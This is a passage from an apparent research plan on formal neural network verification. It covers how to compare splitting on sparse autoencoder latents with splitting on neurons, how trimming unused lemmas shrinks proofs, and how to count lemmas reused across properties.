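The results should include the number of properties proved, the number of leaves, the total time and the time needed to check the finished proofs. Total time includes choosing splits, applying their constraints and discarding cases that contain no inputs. The number of leaves could be misleading on its own, because in the earlier nn4sys tests fewer subproblems took longer in total. An unsolved property should count as taking at least the full time limit.

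Training time belongs in a separate column, because it pays off only if enough properties share the SAE.

If latents beat neurons but only match random directions, the benefit comes from slanted cuts in general. If they only match principal components, sparsity adds nothing. The case for SAE latents would be strong if splitting on them took less total time than splitting on any alternative, for most properties and most of the five SAEs. A failure on a small image classifier would leave the question open for language models, where features may be sparser and more useful.

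### Trimming proofs before comparing them

Raw proof size can be misleading because a verifier records many lemmas that the proof doesn't use. Each lemma is a range for a neuron that the verifier works out during the search. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* describes how to remove the unnecessary ones. The method works back from the leaves to find every lemma that their proofs use, directly or through other lemmas, and deletes the rest.

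It then looks for slack. The proof at a leaf combines the network's equations into a quantity that must equal zero, then uses the known ranges to show that this quantity is below zero. This contradiction rules out the leaf. Suppose the quantity is at most −2, and undoing a lemma's tightening of a range raises that limit to −1. The contradiction still holds, so the leaf doesn't need that lemma.

The table gives average results on problems that all the tested methods solved. Proof size is the number of leaves plus the number of lemmas.

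| Benchmark | Size before | Size after | Checking before | Checking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 s | 8 s |
| CORA | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |
| MaxLeaky | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |

The search itself became 11% slower on ACAS Xu and 24% slower on CORA. Smaller proofs also use less memory. The original verifier ran out of memory 57 times on 180 ACAS Xu problems. Removing unused lemmas eliminated these failures and raised the number of properties proved from 82 to 107.

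Trimming doesn't change the number of leaves, because the proof needs all of them, but it can change which split gives the shorter proof. Suppose splitting on latents gives a proof with 10,000 entries, 80% of them unnecessary, and splitting on neurons gives one with 6,000, 40% of them unnecessary. The latent proof is longer before trimming, but afterward it has 2,000 entries and the neuron proof has 3,600. The test should therefore trim every proof before comparing sizes. The trimmed size is still only an upper limit on the size of the shortest proof, because the method finds the fewest lemmas for each step, which may not be the fewest for the whole proof.

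Latent splits may also produce entries that take longer to check. In Marabou, fixing a neuron's phase only changes the ranges of existing variables. Splitting on a latent would require a new variable and an equation linking it to neurons in its layer, often most of them. *Proof Minimization* suggests that lemmas with fewer terms are quicker to check, so checking time is a safer measure than the number of entries.

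### Counting reused lemmas once

Lemma reuse complicates the count because the proof of one property can contain work done for another. Elsaleh and colleagues carried ruled-out combinations of neuron phases over to later problems and found that the gain depended on how closely the problems were related. Reuse cut the average time to search for the largest safe perturbation of an image from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds. When they repeatedly split the input region to certify a spacecraft controller's safety, the average fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. When they searched for small sets of pixels that determine a classification, the final sets were nearly the same size with reuse (844 pixels) as without it (849 pixels).

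The same reasoning would work for latents. Suppose the verifier finds that no violation is possible when latent 7 is above 0.5 and latent 12 is above 0.3. This also rules out a violation when latent 7 is above 0.8 and latent 12 is above 0.3, but not when latent 7 is only known to be above 0.2. Using the same thresholds for all properties would make such facts easier to reuse.

A shared lemma should count once for the whole collection of properties. Suppose ten proofs each have 1,200 entries, 1,000 of them shared by all ten. Counting each proof separately gives 12,000 entries, while counting the shared part once gives 3,000. The order of the properties also matters, because facts proved for a large perturbation apply to smaller ones but not the other way round. The test should therefore use the same order for every kind of split and report totals with and without reuse.
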